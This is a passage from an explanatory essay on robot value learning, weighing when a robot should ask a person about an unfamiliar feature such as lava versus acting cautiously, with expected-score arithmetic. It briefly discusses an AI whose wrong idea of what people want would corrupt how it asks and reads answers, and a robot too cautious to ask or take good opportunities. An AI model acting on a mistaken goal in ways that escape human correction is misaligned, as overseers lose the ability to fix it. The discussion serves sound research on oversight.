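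If the AI were motivated to learn what people want, it could use its intelligence to find a good way to ask. Byrnes objects that asking would then no longer safeguard that part of its motivation. If the AI had the wrong idea of "what people want", it would use that same idea to decide what to ask and how to interpret the answer.

The robot methods avoid this difficulty only because their features are simple. A person knows what distance to a laptop means, and can show it by moving an arm if they can't describe it. Bobu and colleagues admit that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Language models can now put abstract distinctions into words, which should help, but a fluent question may still leave out the important part of the conflict.

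### What an answer is worth

Asking takes someone's time, while caution can waste the robot's. In the example of the two paths, a robot that asks what the lava is worth before choosing scores −8, −4 or 6, for an average of −2. Crossing without asking averages −4, and going round always scores −8. A robot that plans by the average should therefore ask if the penalty for asking is less than 2 points.

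The cautious robot considers only the worst case, so it has no reason to ask the designer about the lava. The worst answer would be that the lava is worth −10, and the robot would then go round and score −8. It can also score −8 by going round without asking, so even a small penalty for asking would make asking the worse choice by its own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, but a robot like this would need some separate reason to ask them.

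A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. The paper's example is a giant pot of gold, which the robot would steer around just as it does lava. With the values in our example, going round loses an average of 6 points a trip compared with knowing the answer, while crossing blindly loses only 2. But if lava's worst value is −100 instead of −10, crossing averages −34 points and going round is clearly the better guess. Caution is therefore most useful when a mistake could be disastrous and a detour loses little.

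Asking a person about unfamiliar ground is more worthwhile when the robot will cross it often. If a household robot will cross the same unfamiliar rug 50 times, one answer improves all 50 trips, so it is worth interrupting someone on the first. If the robot will meet something only once, avoiding it is usually little trouble. Merker and colleagues note that people give worse answers when they have to consider many features at once, so questions become less useful as they multiply.

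This arithmetic does not help a robot that has no feature for lava and gets no unusual readings from it. Someone has to stop the robot before it reaches the lava, because a correction after that may come too late for the robot to learn from.
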